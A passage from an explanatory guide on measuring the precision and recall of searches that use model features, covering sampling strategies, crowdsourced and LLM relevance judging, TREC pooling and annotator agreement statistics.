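| 1,000 | 1% | 0.85 |

The figures treat each draw as independent, which is slightly cautious for a sample without repeats. By these figures, an evaluator can claim recall of at least 0.80 only after judging about 680 texts and finding none of them relevant. In this dataset, 680 texts would include about three relevant ones, so the evaluator could not make the claim even though it is true.

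Measuring recall well requires annotators to read more texts. Two relevant texts in a sample of 500 would give a recall estimate of 0.81, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.55 to 0.97. Nine in a sample of 2,000 would give 0.80, with an interval from about 0.67 to 0.90. That many texts is a lot to read for one feature and one query, so an evaluator with a smaller budget may do better to report precision and a lower bound on recall.

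### Using a second search to find missed texts

A keyword search or a different retriever can divide the zero stratum into a part where relevant texts are common and a part where they are rare. If a search for "perhaps", "may" and similar words returned 600 of the 9,100 texts, including 30 of the 40 hedging texts, the other 8,500 would contain only ten that hedge.

The evaluator samples 200 of the keyword hits and 400 of the remaining texts. About ten of the sampled keyword hits will be relevant, each representing three texts, which gives a stable estimate of 30 relevant texts. There is about a 62 per cent chance that annotators will find no relevant texts in the other sample, and a single relevant text there would represent about 21. Estimated recall would typically be 0.84 if they find none and 0.76 if they find one, a smaller drop than the earlier one from 1.00 to 0.47. These 600 judgements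 give about the same precision as 1,200 drawn at random from the whole zero stratum.

Annotators need to see some of the 8,500 remaining texts. Given the 30 misses found through keywords, recall is at most about 0.84, but we can't tell from them how much lower it is. Both searches are most likely to miss evasive answers like the one about France and Belgium. Another search using a different method, such as embeddings, may find some of these, but a random sample of the rest is still necessary.

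As a shortcut, some evaluators measure the feature's recall only on the relevant texts that another search found. This gives the right answer if the other search is equally likely to find a relevant text whether or not the feature is active on it. For example, if the feature is active on 160 of 200 relevant texts, its recall is 0.80. If a keyword search finds 120 of those 160 texts and 30 of the 40 that the feature missed, the estimate is 120 / 150, which is also 0.80. But both methods may be better at finding obvious cases. If the keyword search finds only 10 of the 40 missed texts, the estimate rises to 120 / 130, or 0.92.

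### A crowdsourced study with importance sampling

The fullest test of these ideas on model activations used images. In *Beyond Top Activations*, researchers at the University of California San Diego set out to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the described concept across a whole dataset, using paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Labelling all 50,000 images for one neuron and one description would cost about $600, and a few thousand neurons could cost around $1 million, so they tried to use fewer images and fewer ratings per image.

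They chose images by importance sampling, which draws more often from inputs that affect the result most. For correlation, an image's contribution is the product of how far its activation and its concept label lie from their averages. The ideal sample would draw images in proportion to the size of this product, but the labels are unknown before the study. SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, supplied estimates. The sampling probability was

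$$q(x) = 0.8\,q^{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

where *p* is the uniform distribution. Each judged image then received the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), which undoes the uneven sampling. Thanks to the uniform fifth, even an image that SigLIP considers hopeless has some chance of selection, and no weight can exceed 5.

The method depends heavily on how well the guiding model recognises the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* grouped 2,048 neurons by SigLIP's AUC for their concepts and compared the average relative error in correlation after 180 images:

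| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 0.271 | 0.268 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 0.408 | 0.351 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 0.447 | 0.299 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 0.513 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 and above | 1,059 | 0.677 | 0.089 |

SigLIP could detect over half the concepts almost perfectly, so the average saving mostly reflects easy cases. Guidance from a near-random model did no harm but saved almost nothing. A language model guiding a search for hedging might fall between these two cases, and the evaluator would have to check it against human judgements. Sampling by activation alone, which needs no guiding model, also clearly beat uniform sampling. The best version used the squared distance from the average activation and again drew a fifth of the sample uniformly.

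A search test also needs a different sampling formula. Texts with zero activation lie close to a sparse feature's average activation, so they contribute little to correlation and the study's formula would rarely select them, but recall depends on how many of them are relevant. The method's general rule is to sample texts in proportion to their contribution to the quantity being estimated. For a count of missed texts, this means ignoring activation within the zero stratum and favouring texts that the guiding model scores as relevant. Even then, a single text can have a large effect on the estimate. With 200 draws from 10,000 texts, a fifth of them again uniform, a relevant text that the guiding model had scored as irrelevant would count as up to 250 texts.

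### Combining several people's ratings

Each task in *Beyond Top Activations* showed workers a description and 15 images, and they selected the images that contained the described concept. The paper estimated that about 23 per cent of their ratings were wrong, although it used only US workers with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 per cent.

The researchers combined the ratings with Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. If *y* of *m* raters say yes, each rater errs with probability η, and β is the probability of the concept before anyone has rated the image, then

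$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^y\eta^{m-y}}{\beta(1-\eta)^y\eta^{m-y} + (1-\beta)\eta^y(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

The prior β was either 0.05 for every image or an estimate from SigLIP for that image. With η at 0.23 and three raters, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Yes votes out of 3 | Majority vote | Probability, prior 0.05 | Probability, prior 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | 0.00 | 0.04 |
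| 1 | Absent | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Present | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Present | 0.66 | 0.98 |

Two yes votes are weak evidence for a rare concept. If 50 of 1,000 images contain the concept, about 20 of the 50 would get exactly two yes votes, but so would about 116 of the other 950. A majority vote would count all 136 as examples of the concept. This also matters for feature search because relevant texts are rarest in the zero stratum, where one mistaken yes can be counted as hundreds of texts.

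The formula assumes that every image and concept is equally hard to rate. The researchers also tried a version with varying error rates, but it did slightly worse, possibly because nine ratings were too few to estimate each image's difficulty. Neither version accounts for descriptions that raters misunderstand in the same way.

### How much did the two methods save?

*Beyond Top Activations* tested the combination in a simulation with 23 per cent label noise and in a trial with real workers. The trial covered ten neurons from ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image. The researchers compared the results with existing labels from ImageNet, the dataset used to train the classifier. Combining the two methods gave the lowest error in both tests. In the simulation, uniform sampling with a majority vote needed 40 times as many ratings to reach the same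 error.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes a roughly 13-fold saving to guided sampling and a roughly 3-fold saving to the rating model. An early version claimed about 30-fold and 5-fold, and a poster for the paper put the total at about 60-fold. Someone planning a study of text features should therefore run a pilot before relying on any of these figures.

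The main study used 100 random neurons from each of two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, and five methods for writing descriptions, giving 1,000 neuron-description pairs. Three workers rated each of 180 images per pair. The total cost was $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 without the two cost-saving methods. The trial with real workers suggested that, with a budget of this size, the expected error in the correlation is around 20 per cent using the SigLIP prior and around 25 per cent using the fixed prior.

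Linear Explanations, a method that fits descriptions to the whole range of activations, ranked first, but its average correlation was only about 0.2. Methods that relied on large language models and the strongest activations did not beat simpler ones. The researchers suggest that looking only at strong activations made those descriptions too specific.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, the size of Linear Explanations' lead depends on the prior. For ViT-B-16, its average correlation was 0.25 with the SigLIP prior but only 0.10 with the fixed prior. With the fixed prior, its lead over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, was not statistically significant for either model. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its descriptions, so a SigLIP prior may favour it by repeating some of the same judgements. The order of the other methods also changed somewhat, but Linear Explanations came first under every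 way of combining ratings.

The best way to use the guiding model, SigLIP, also depended on the number of ratings per pair. With up to about 100 ratings, SigLIP alone was at least as accurate as a study that combined it with workers. The combination was most accurate between 100 and 1,000 ratings, and above that, human ratings with the fixed prior were more accurate. A model's guesses can therefore help when there are few ratings, but it is better to leave them out when there are many.

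Another experiment in the paper resembles a feature search. For each class in an unfamiliar image dataset, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest to the class name, then measured how well its activation separated that class from the others. Neurons chosen through Linear Explanations had an average AUC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10, which has ten object classes, and 0.73 on Places365, which contains scenes. The methods with better correlations mostly chose better neurons. This is encouraging evidence that judging across the whole range helps in choosing a feature, although AUC doesn't measure how many hits would be wrong for a rare class.

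The researchers also chose relatively unambiguous ImageNet classes for their trial, which are much easier to define than hedging or sycophancy. They warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge. They also suspect that descriptions based on strong activations would do better on sparse autoencoder features, which are more likely to respond to one concept.

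### Pooled judging at TREC

Evaluators who want to compare several searches face the same shortage of judgements, and a sample drawn from one feature's activation bands suits only that feature. TREC deals with this through pooling. Each participating system submits a ranked list for every topic. The organisers merge the top documents from each list, traditionally 100 per list, and remove duplicates. Assessors judge everything in this pool, and all documents outside it count as irrelevant in the scoring.

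Pooling works well when many different systems contribute, because a relevant document needs to rank highly in only one of them. In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Justin Zobel (1998) found that TREC's comparisons between systems appeared reliable, but concluded that recall was overestimated because many relevant documents had probably never entered the pools.

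A system that did not contribute to the pool can score unfairly low compared with one whose results are all in the pool. For instance, a new feature search might return 100 texts, 60 of which are in an existing pool, with 42 of those 60 judged relevant. If 24 of the 40 unjudged texts are also relevant, true precision is 0.66, but the standard scoring gives 0.42.

Larger collections make this worse. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections*, showed that pools that are small relative to the collection favour relevant documents containing words from the topic's title. This bias would especially harm property-based retrieval. If keyword and embedding searches supplied the pool for "responses that hedge", it would be full of texts that use hedging words or discuss hedging, and a search by the feature might return evasive answers that nobody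 had judged.

The simplest remedy is to include the feature's hits in the pool from the start, or to judge its unjudged hits before comparing scores. Any new relevant texts this finds raise the known total, so the evaluator must recalculate recall for every search. The evaluator can then use a random sample from outside the pool, weighted as above, to estimate what all the searches missed. Jiang and colleagues avoided pooling by having a language model judge every text for every query.

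### Recall in legal document review

Lawyers need to estimate recall when they search large collections for documents they must disclose to the other side. Reviewers can draw a random sample of the documents the search rejected and use it to estimate elusion, the share of rejected documents that are relevant. Multiplying elusion by the number of rejected documents gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the search missed. The same calculation applies to texts with zero activation.

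Low elusion doesn't mean high recall. In the running example, elusion at the zero threshold is 40 / 9,100, or 0.44 per cent, and recall is 0.80. If the search had found only 10 relevant texts instead of 160, elusion would still be 0.44 per cent, but recall would be 0.20. Anyone reporting elusion should therefore also report how many relevant texts the search found.

TREC's Legal Track, which ran from 2006 to 2011, used stratified sampling to choose documents for judging. In its interactive task, organisers grouped documents by which teams had returned them, including a large group that no team had returned, and sampled each group separately. An evaluator comparing several features can group texts by which features returned them, sample in the same way, and use one set of judgements for every comparison.

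The best-known study of recall in legal search, David Blair and M. E. Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), tested a database of about 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a large lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents for each request and kept revising their searches until they believed they had found that many.

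Relevant documents were too rare for a random sample of the whole database to be practical, so Blair and Maron sampled parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing where they came from. Average recall was about 20 per cent. The samples left out the rest of the collection, so this was an upper limit, like the 0.84 from the keyword search above. Precision averaged about 79 per cent, so most of the documents the lawyers had seen were relevant, but they had missed at least four-fifths of the relevant documents in the database.

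## How closely do annotators agree, and what does disagreement do to the scores?

Most of the calculations so far have treated the annotators' judgments as correct. But two careful annotators often judge the same text differently, and this disagreement hardly affects some scores while making others too unreliable to use.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators, A and B, judge the same 100 responses for hedging:

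| | B: relevant | B: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 2 | 2 |
| A: not relevant | 2 | 94 |

Raw agreement, the share of texts on which annotators A and B give the same verdict, is 96 per cent here. Almost all of it comes from responses that plainly don't hedge, which both rejected. Raw agreement would have been 100 per cent if both had rejected every text without reading it. Of the six texts that at least one of them accepted, both accepted only two, an overlap of 0.33.

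Cohen's kappa allows for agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators gave their verdicts at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. A and B each accepted 4 per cent of the texts, so $p_e$ is 0.04² + 0.96², or 0.923, and kappa is 0.48. If half the texts had contained hedging and the annotators had still disagreed on four, kappa would be 0.92.

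Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled among the texts. Alpha is also 0.48 in this example. It is more practical than kappa because it works with any number of annotators and with texts that some of them skipped. On a graded scale, it can count a disagreement between 0 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3.

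Both statistics depend on how common the concept is among the judged texts. Suppose two annotators each reject 10 per cent of relevant texts by mistake and accept 1 per cent of irrelevant ones, independently of each other. In the four strata of the running example, they would get these results:

| Stratum | Share relevant | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Middle | 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
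| Weak | 6% | 97% | 0.75 |
| Zero | 0.4% | 98% | 0.25 |

The annotators are equally careful in every row, but kappa is low at zero activation because relevant texts are so rare there that most "relevant" verdicts are mistakes. A single kappa for a sample with equal numbers from each stratum mostly reflects how the evaluator mixed the strata, so it is better to report agreement for each stratum separately.

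### Replacing one assessor's judgements with another's

In the classic experiment on assessor disagreement, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested whether TREC's comparisons between search systems would hold with different assessors. At the fourth TREC, the person who wrote each topic had judged its documents. Two other assessors then rejudged up to 200 of the relevant documents and 200 of the irrelevant ones for each topic.

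Voorhees had judgements from three assessors for each of 48 topics. Choosing one assessor per topic gives an enormous number of possible sets of judgements, and she ranked the systems by mean average precision under many of them. The assessors agreed only moderately, with an overlap of 0.42 to 0.49 between the original assessor and the others. Yet the average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.938, so only about 3 per cent of pairs of systems changed order. In her slides, Voorhees reports similar results for other query sets, measures and groups of assessors.

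The scores changed with the assessor, but the ranking of systems can stay the same because a strict assessor tends to lower every system's score. Voorhees concludes that the absolute value of a score is "not meaningful" and that only comparisons are meaningful.

Her figures also somewhat overstate agreement. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) notes that she calculated overlap only on the rejudged documents, which included 91 per cent of the relevant documents but only 14 per cent of the irrelevant ones. It estimates overlap for the whole pool at 0.30 and 0.35. For one of the two pairs of assessors, its figures imply raw agreement of 91 per cent and a kappa of about 0.44, close to the example of A and B.

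*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 43 queries from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged the passages, with two researchers per query. The task was harder than in Voorhees's study because the scale had four grades and no narrative explained the queries. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators, ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 with four grades and from 0.31 to 0.44 with two.

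Under the new judgements, the rankings of systems had an average Kendall correlation of 0.897 with the original rankings. Scores mostly fell, however, and systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved up or down the most.

Much of the disagreement arose because annotators read the query differently. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined someone who wanted to know how the condition would affect a brother or sister. Another imagined a medical reader who wanted only the specific types of this speech disorder, and rejected nearly everything. Kappa for the query was 0.06. A later trial, which covered only three queries, gave annotators fixed narratives. Parry and colleagues concluded from it that a query's ambiguous wording matters more than which narrative annotators follow.

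### Does this reassure someone testing one feature?

Voorhees's result is useful for comparing searches, but someone testing a single feature usually wants to know whether it is good enough, which depends on the absolute score. Suppose a team needs at least 70 per cent of its hits to be relevant. One annotator judges 60 of the feature's 100 hits relevant and 50 of a rival search's 100, while another judges 75 and 65 relevant. Both rank the feature above its rival, but it meets the team's requirement only on the second annotator's judgments. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) similarly argues that TREC-style tests can compare legal search methods but can't establish how well any particular search went.

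Even the order of two searches is less reliable when there is only one query. Voorhees averaged over 48 topics, so one assessor's odd reading of a topic had little influence. A test of a hedging feature has only one query, so an annotator who reads "hedge" unusually will affect the whole result. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* also cites exceptions to the stable rankings at TREC. In the Legal Track's interactive task, correcting assessors' errors changed the systems' relative scores considerably. In a simulation by Carterette and Soboroff, rankings stayed stable when assessors marked too few documents relevant, but were disrupted when assessors marked too many.

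An absolute score is easier to interpret beside the score a person would get. A feature that returned exactly the texts B accepts would have precision and recall of only 0.50 when judged by A. Voorhees put the practical upper limit for TREC at 65 per cent for both precision and recall, because her assessors agreed at that level. Students who judged documents for *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) reached almost the same figures. By this standard, the hedging feature's precision and recall of 0.60 at the middle threshold could be close to what a second annotator would achieve. The evaluator can check by scoring one annotator against the other on the same sample, with the same weights.

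Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, reject this limit. They treat each verdict as imperfect evidence of whether a document is truly relevant, so a search can come closer to the truth than any one assessor. In their simulation with the same TREC data, computer-assisted review achieved higher recall and precision than either alternate assessor. Their argument assumes that every document is either relevant or not "in its own right". That is plausible for the official records they also studied, but less so for hedging, because two people may disagree about what counts as hedging.

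### When people see patterns in random sentences

In the experiments above, annotators had a query before they saw the texts. People who browse features often read the strongest hits first and then decide what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable these impressions are.

They studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, which give each sentence one activation apiece. The 624,712 sentences came from Quora questions, two selections from Wikipedia, and online novels. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences of three types:

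- the ten that most strongly activated a randomly chosen neuron
- the ten that scored highest on a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted mixture of neurons
- ten drawn at random from one of the datasets

Two annotators examined each set, decided whether the sentences shared a pattern, and marked the ones that had it. A pattern could be any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or sentence length. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

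| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators conflicted | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 0.71 |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | −0.08 |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 0.15 |

The alphas are rough because they are calculated from the study's small counts. For random directions, alpha is slightly below zero even though the annotators agreed on 82 per cent of the sets. They said yes to almost everything, so chance alone would produce about as much agreement.

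Both annotators found a pattern in 14 per cent of the random sets, and at least one did in 52 per cent. An evaluator relying on a single annotator would have recorded a pattern in about a third of the sets. The six annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets, sometimes several in the same set.

Random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern among the top sentences doesn't show that a neuron is special. That may not matter for search, since a random direction that returns the right texts is still useful. The patterns also changed with the dataset, which is a more serious problem for search. On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with dates. In novels, they were about someone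 taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why a direction can seem to mean different things in different datasets. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so the sentences that most strongly activate a direction come from a different region in each dataset. Sentences close together in that space tend to resemble one another, which creates a pattern in whichever region is involved. And annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 1.9 per cent of the neuron-word pairs tested, far more than chance predicts, the word became steadily more or less common as activation rose in all four datasets.

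The study did not test SAE features, which may be more consistent than BERT's neurons. Its annotators could also name any pattern, whereas annotators judging texts against a fixed query have much less room to imagine one. A searcher who reads the top hits to choose a feature or word the query has the same freedom as the study's annotators, which is another reason to test the feature on new texts from the dataset to be searched.

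### Blinding and control texts

Hiding the activations from annotators, as recommended in the section on vague concepts, works only if annotators can't guess them from the texts. An annotator who receives 50 texts and finds that 45 of them hedge will soon guess that these are the strong hits. Cormack and Grossman note that the order of documents and the proportion of relevant ones are known to influence judgements. Every batch should therefore mix texts from all the strata. Mixing also matters because, if one person judged all the strong hits and a stricter person judged the rest, their difference in strictness would look like an effect of activation.

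Random texts are also not enough as a control. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had compared the neurons only with random sentences, and not with random directions, the neurons would have looked remarkable. A test of a hedging feature could include the top hits of a few randomly chosen features. If annotators accept many of these as hedging, their standard is probably too loose, or hedging is more common in the dataset than the evaluator thought.

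An evaluator can estimate the annotators' false-positive rate by adding control texts that several experts have agreed are irrelevant and counting how many the annotators accept. Random texts need to be checked before they are used as controls, because a few of them do hedge.

### How a small error rate distorts recall

The false-positive rate is important because irrelevant texts are so numerous. In the running example, the feature is active on 160 hedging responses and 740 others, and at zero on 40 and 9,060. If annotators read everything and wrongly accept 1 per cent of the irrelevant responses, they add about 7 to the relevant hits and about 91 to the texts that the search seems to have missed. Measured recall is then

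$$\frac{160 + 7}{(160 + 7) + (40 + 91)} \approx 0.56$$

instead of 0.80. Other error rates give these results:

| Irrelevant texts wrongly accepted | Spurious relevant texts at zero activation | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 0.5% | 45 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 91 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 453 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Precision barely changes, because only 740 of the hits are irrelevant. At an error rate of 1 per cent, about 96 per cent of the hits that annotators accept actually hedge, compared with about 31 per cent of the texts they accept at zero activation.

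Mistaken rejections do less harm if they are evenly spread. If annotators miss a tenth of all hedging responses and make no other mistakes, recall stays at 0.80, because hits and misses fall by the same proportion. But evasive answers without hedging words are hard for both annotators and the feature to detect. If annotators overlook half of the 40 responses at zero activation and none of the others, measured recall rises to 0.89.

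Reading more texts doesn't solve either problem. It reduces the sampling error in recall, which *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies, but annotators still make mistakes at the same rate. In a random sample of 500 texts with zero activation, they would mark about seven as relevant, five of them wrongly, and each of the seven would count as 18 texts in the estimate.

A rate of 1 per cent isn't unusually high. *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval* (2018) cites measured error rates of 1.5 per cent for a carefully made set of judgements and 10 per cent for individual crowd workers, counting errors of both kinds. At the fourth TREC, the alternate assessors accepted about 5 and 8 per cent of the documents the original assessors had rejected. In Parry and colleagues' study, 13 per cent of a sample of rejected passages received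 a higher grade the second time, although most rose only to "related".

The TREC documents were harder to judge than most texts at zero activation would be, since search systems had already ranked them highly. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* found that second assessors nearly always confirmed the rejection of low-ranked documents, but often overturned the rejection of high-ranked ones. In a simulation where assessors' errors did not depend on rank, the systems' scores came out at half their true values or less. The example's uniform 1 per cent error rate is therefore a simplification. An evaluator should measure the error rate on texts with zero activation, because a rate measured on borderline hits could be far too high for those texts.

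### Majority votes, adjudication and error models

The usual remedy is to use more annotators. If three annotators each accept 1 per cent of irrelevant texts independently, a majority vote accepts only about 0.03 per cent. That leaves three wrongly accepted texts at zero activation, and recall is 0.79. According to Cormack and Grossman, this takes (1 + *d*)*N* extra judgements for *N* texts, where *d* is the share on which the first two annotators disagree. For 500 texts with 2 per cent disagreement, that is 510 extra judgements.

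A second annotator can recheck only the texts that the first annotator accepted, which is about seven in a sample of 500 at zero activation. This takes much less work than rechecking the whole sample, and it would remove nearly all the texts accepted by mistake. It can't recover relevant texts that the first annotator missed. The evaluator must also apply the same rule to the hits, or the two halves of the recall calculation will follow different standards.

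Both methods depend on annotators making different mistakes. If everyone misreads "you might want to let it cool" as hedging, the majority label will be wrong. A majority vote among error-prone crowd workers is also weak evidence that a rare concept is present, as the section on sampling explained, so *Beyond Top Activations* combined their ratings with a prior probability.

In adjudication, somebody with authority over the definition settles the disputed texts. Cormack and Grossman's study used one adjudicator, Roger Christman, a Virginia state archivist who had classified 401,960 emails from a governor's administration. He later judged 2,798 of them again without seeing his first verdicts, and contradicted himself on 901. He judged those 901 a third time, and the researchers treated that verdict as final. The sample was stratified, so his rate of contradiction across all the emails may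 have been lower. Still, some disagreement remains even when the same person applies the same definition.

Adjudication gives each disputed text a single verdict, but that verdict depends on the adjudicator. Adjudication can also favour the feature if the evaluator reviews only the feature's rejected hits, because each correction raises the feature's score while a rival search's rejected hits stay rejected. The adjudicator should see disputed texts from every search and stratum, and the evaluator should calculate kappa or alpha from the verdicts given before adjudication.

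An error model leaves the verdicts alone and corrects the totals. If annotators accept a share *s* of relevant texts and a share *f* of irrelevant ones, then

$$\text{true share relevant} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - f}{s - f}$$

At zero activation, annotators who accept every relevant text and 1 per cent of the others would accept 1.44 per cent of texts. With *f* at 1 per cent and *s* at 1, the formula correctly gives 0.44 per cent, or 40 relevant texts. But the correction is very sensitive to *f*. An evaluator would report a recall of 0.66 if they assumed *f* was 0.5 per cent, and 0.98 if they assumed it was 1.4 per cent. It is hard to estimate *f* that precisely from control texts. If annotators wrongly accept 2 of 200, the 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

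Cormack and Grossman mention latent class analysis, which estimates error rates from the pattern of agreement among several annotators, without known answers. It assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so it would also count a misreading they all share as correct. For rare concepts, rechecking the accepted texts is simpler and safer than correcting for errors afterwards.

### When disagreement is information

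All these remedies treat disagreement as a mistake to remove. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) distinguishes errors, such as those caused by ambiguous instructions, from real differences of opinion. It uses a limited set of texts with two judgements each to predict how relevant an average user would find a result. For a concept like hedging, readers will probably also disagree about the texts that annotators disagree on.

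Researchers don't know how much disagreement is of each type. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports that Grossman and Cormack attributed most disputed verdicts in the TREC Legal Track to clear failures to follow the guidelines, but participants had appealed only the verdicts they considered indefensible. The paper also cites Webber and colleagues, who found that more detailed instructions did not reduce assessors' errors. People may also agree more about which examples belong together than about what to call them. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) had five people group highlighted regions in photographs of birds and name the groups. When the researchers paired one person's groups with another's, 78 per cent of the regions matched on average, but the names for matching groups were much less consistent.

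An evaluator can often distinguish oversights from differences in interpretation by showing each annotator the relevant guideline and the other's reason. Someone who overlooked a sentence will usually change their verdict, while someone with a different idea of hedging will defend it. Corrected oversights belong in the data. For the remaining disagreements, the evaluator can keep every verdict and report the share of annotators who accept each hit, averaged across all hits. Suppose five people judge 100 hits. All five accept 50, three accept another 30, and nobody accepts the last 20. A majority vote gives a precision of 0.80, but annotators accept only 68 of the 100 hits on average.

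An average is misleading when annotators use different definitions. In the earlier example of 100 hits, 55 were vaguer than the facts required and another 35 were merely polite. An annotator who counts politeness as hedging would put precision at 0.90, and one who doesn't would put it at 0.55. The average, about 0.73, matches neither definition. If the evaluator reports both figures with their definitions, searchers can use the one that fits what they are looking for.

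## Can a language model replace the human judges?

A few people can judge several hundred hits for one query, but a benchmark with many queries needs far more judgements. Jiang and colleagues' six test collections contain at least 1.8 million text-query pairs. At ten seconds a pair, one person would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) reports that even judging the pooled documents for a single TREC track usually takes six contractors two to four weeks.

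Jiang and colleagues therefore used an LLM judge, a language model that judges relevance in place of a person. For each text, the judge received a batch of queries and returned a list of ones and zeros, without reasons. Most evidence on whether LLM judgements match human ones comes from ordinary document search.

### Tests on document search

In an early comparison with human judgments, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) used GPT-3.5 with plain, untuned prompts to judge 1,000 topic-document pairs from each of two TREC collections. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, report that GPT-3.5 also rejudged a whole TREC track, and that its ranking of the systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.86 with the human ranking. The 2023 paper still advised against abandoning human assessment, partly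 because language models would end up assessing the output of other language models.

Thomas and colleagues then reported that Microsoft's search engine Bing had used language models alongside expert human labellers since late 2022. They tested the method with a private version of GPT-4 on a TREC collection from 2004, whose human judgements had been public for years and might have been in the model's training data. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, reproduced the method as an open-source tool that anyone could run.

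Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, used UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, at TREC 2024. They collected fresh queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so the model could not have seen any judgements for them. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, each a full set of rankings from one system. Professional assessors judged 27 topics without help from a model, and UMBRELA graded the same passages. The average topic received these grades:

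| Grade | Passages, human assessors | Passages, UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not relevant | 172 | 108 |
| 1, related but no answer | 73 | 115 |
| 2, contains an answer | 57 | 77 |
| 3, dedicated to the query | 27 | 33 |

If grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, UMBRELA accepted 110 passages per topic, 31 per cent more than the 84 the assessors accepted. But the 77 runs ranked similarly under both sets of judgements, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the automatic judgements could replace manual ones for comparing systems.

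### Agreement on texts and agreement on rankings

As with human assessors, a judge that is too generous to every system can still rank them correctly. A correlation of 0.89 means that about 5 or 6 per cent of pairs of systems swap order. Replacing one group of human assessors with another gave correlations of 0.938 in Voorhees's experiment and 0.897 in Parry and colleagues' repetition, so UMBRELA did about as well as a second group of people, although the collections were different.

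Agreement between the model and human judges may also depend on the measure. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites work on Portuguese collections in which model judgements ranked systems in the same order as human judgements for nDCG, but not for precision or recall over the first ten results. A study that reports precision should therefore check agreement on that measure.

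Agreement on single texts is weaker and depends heavily on the prompt. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, asked 15 people and 15 language models to write prompts for the same judging tasks. After discarding unusable prompts, they had 12 sets by people and 12 by models. Three LLM judges then applied the prompts to passages from two TREC tracks. The table gives average kappa with the official human judgements:

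| LLM judge | Yes or no, prompts by models | Yes or no, prompts by people | Four grades, prompts by models | Four grades, prompts by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

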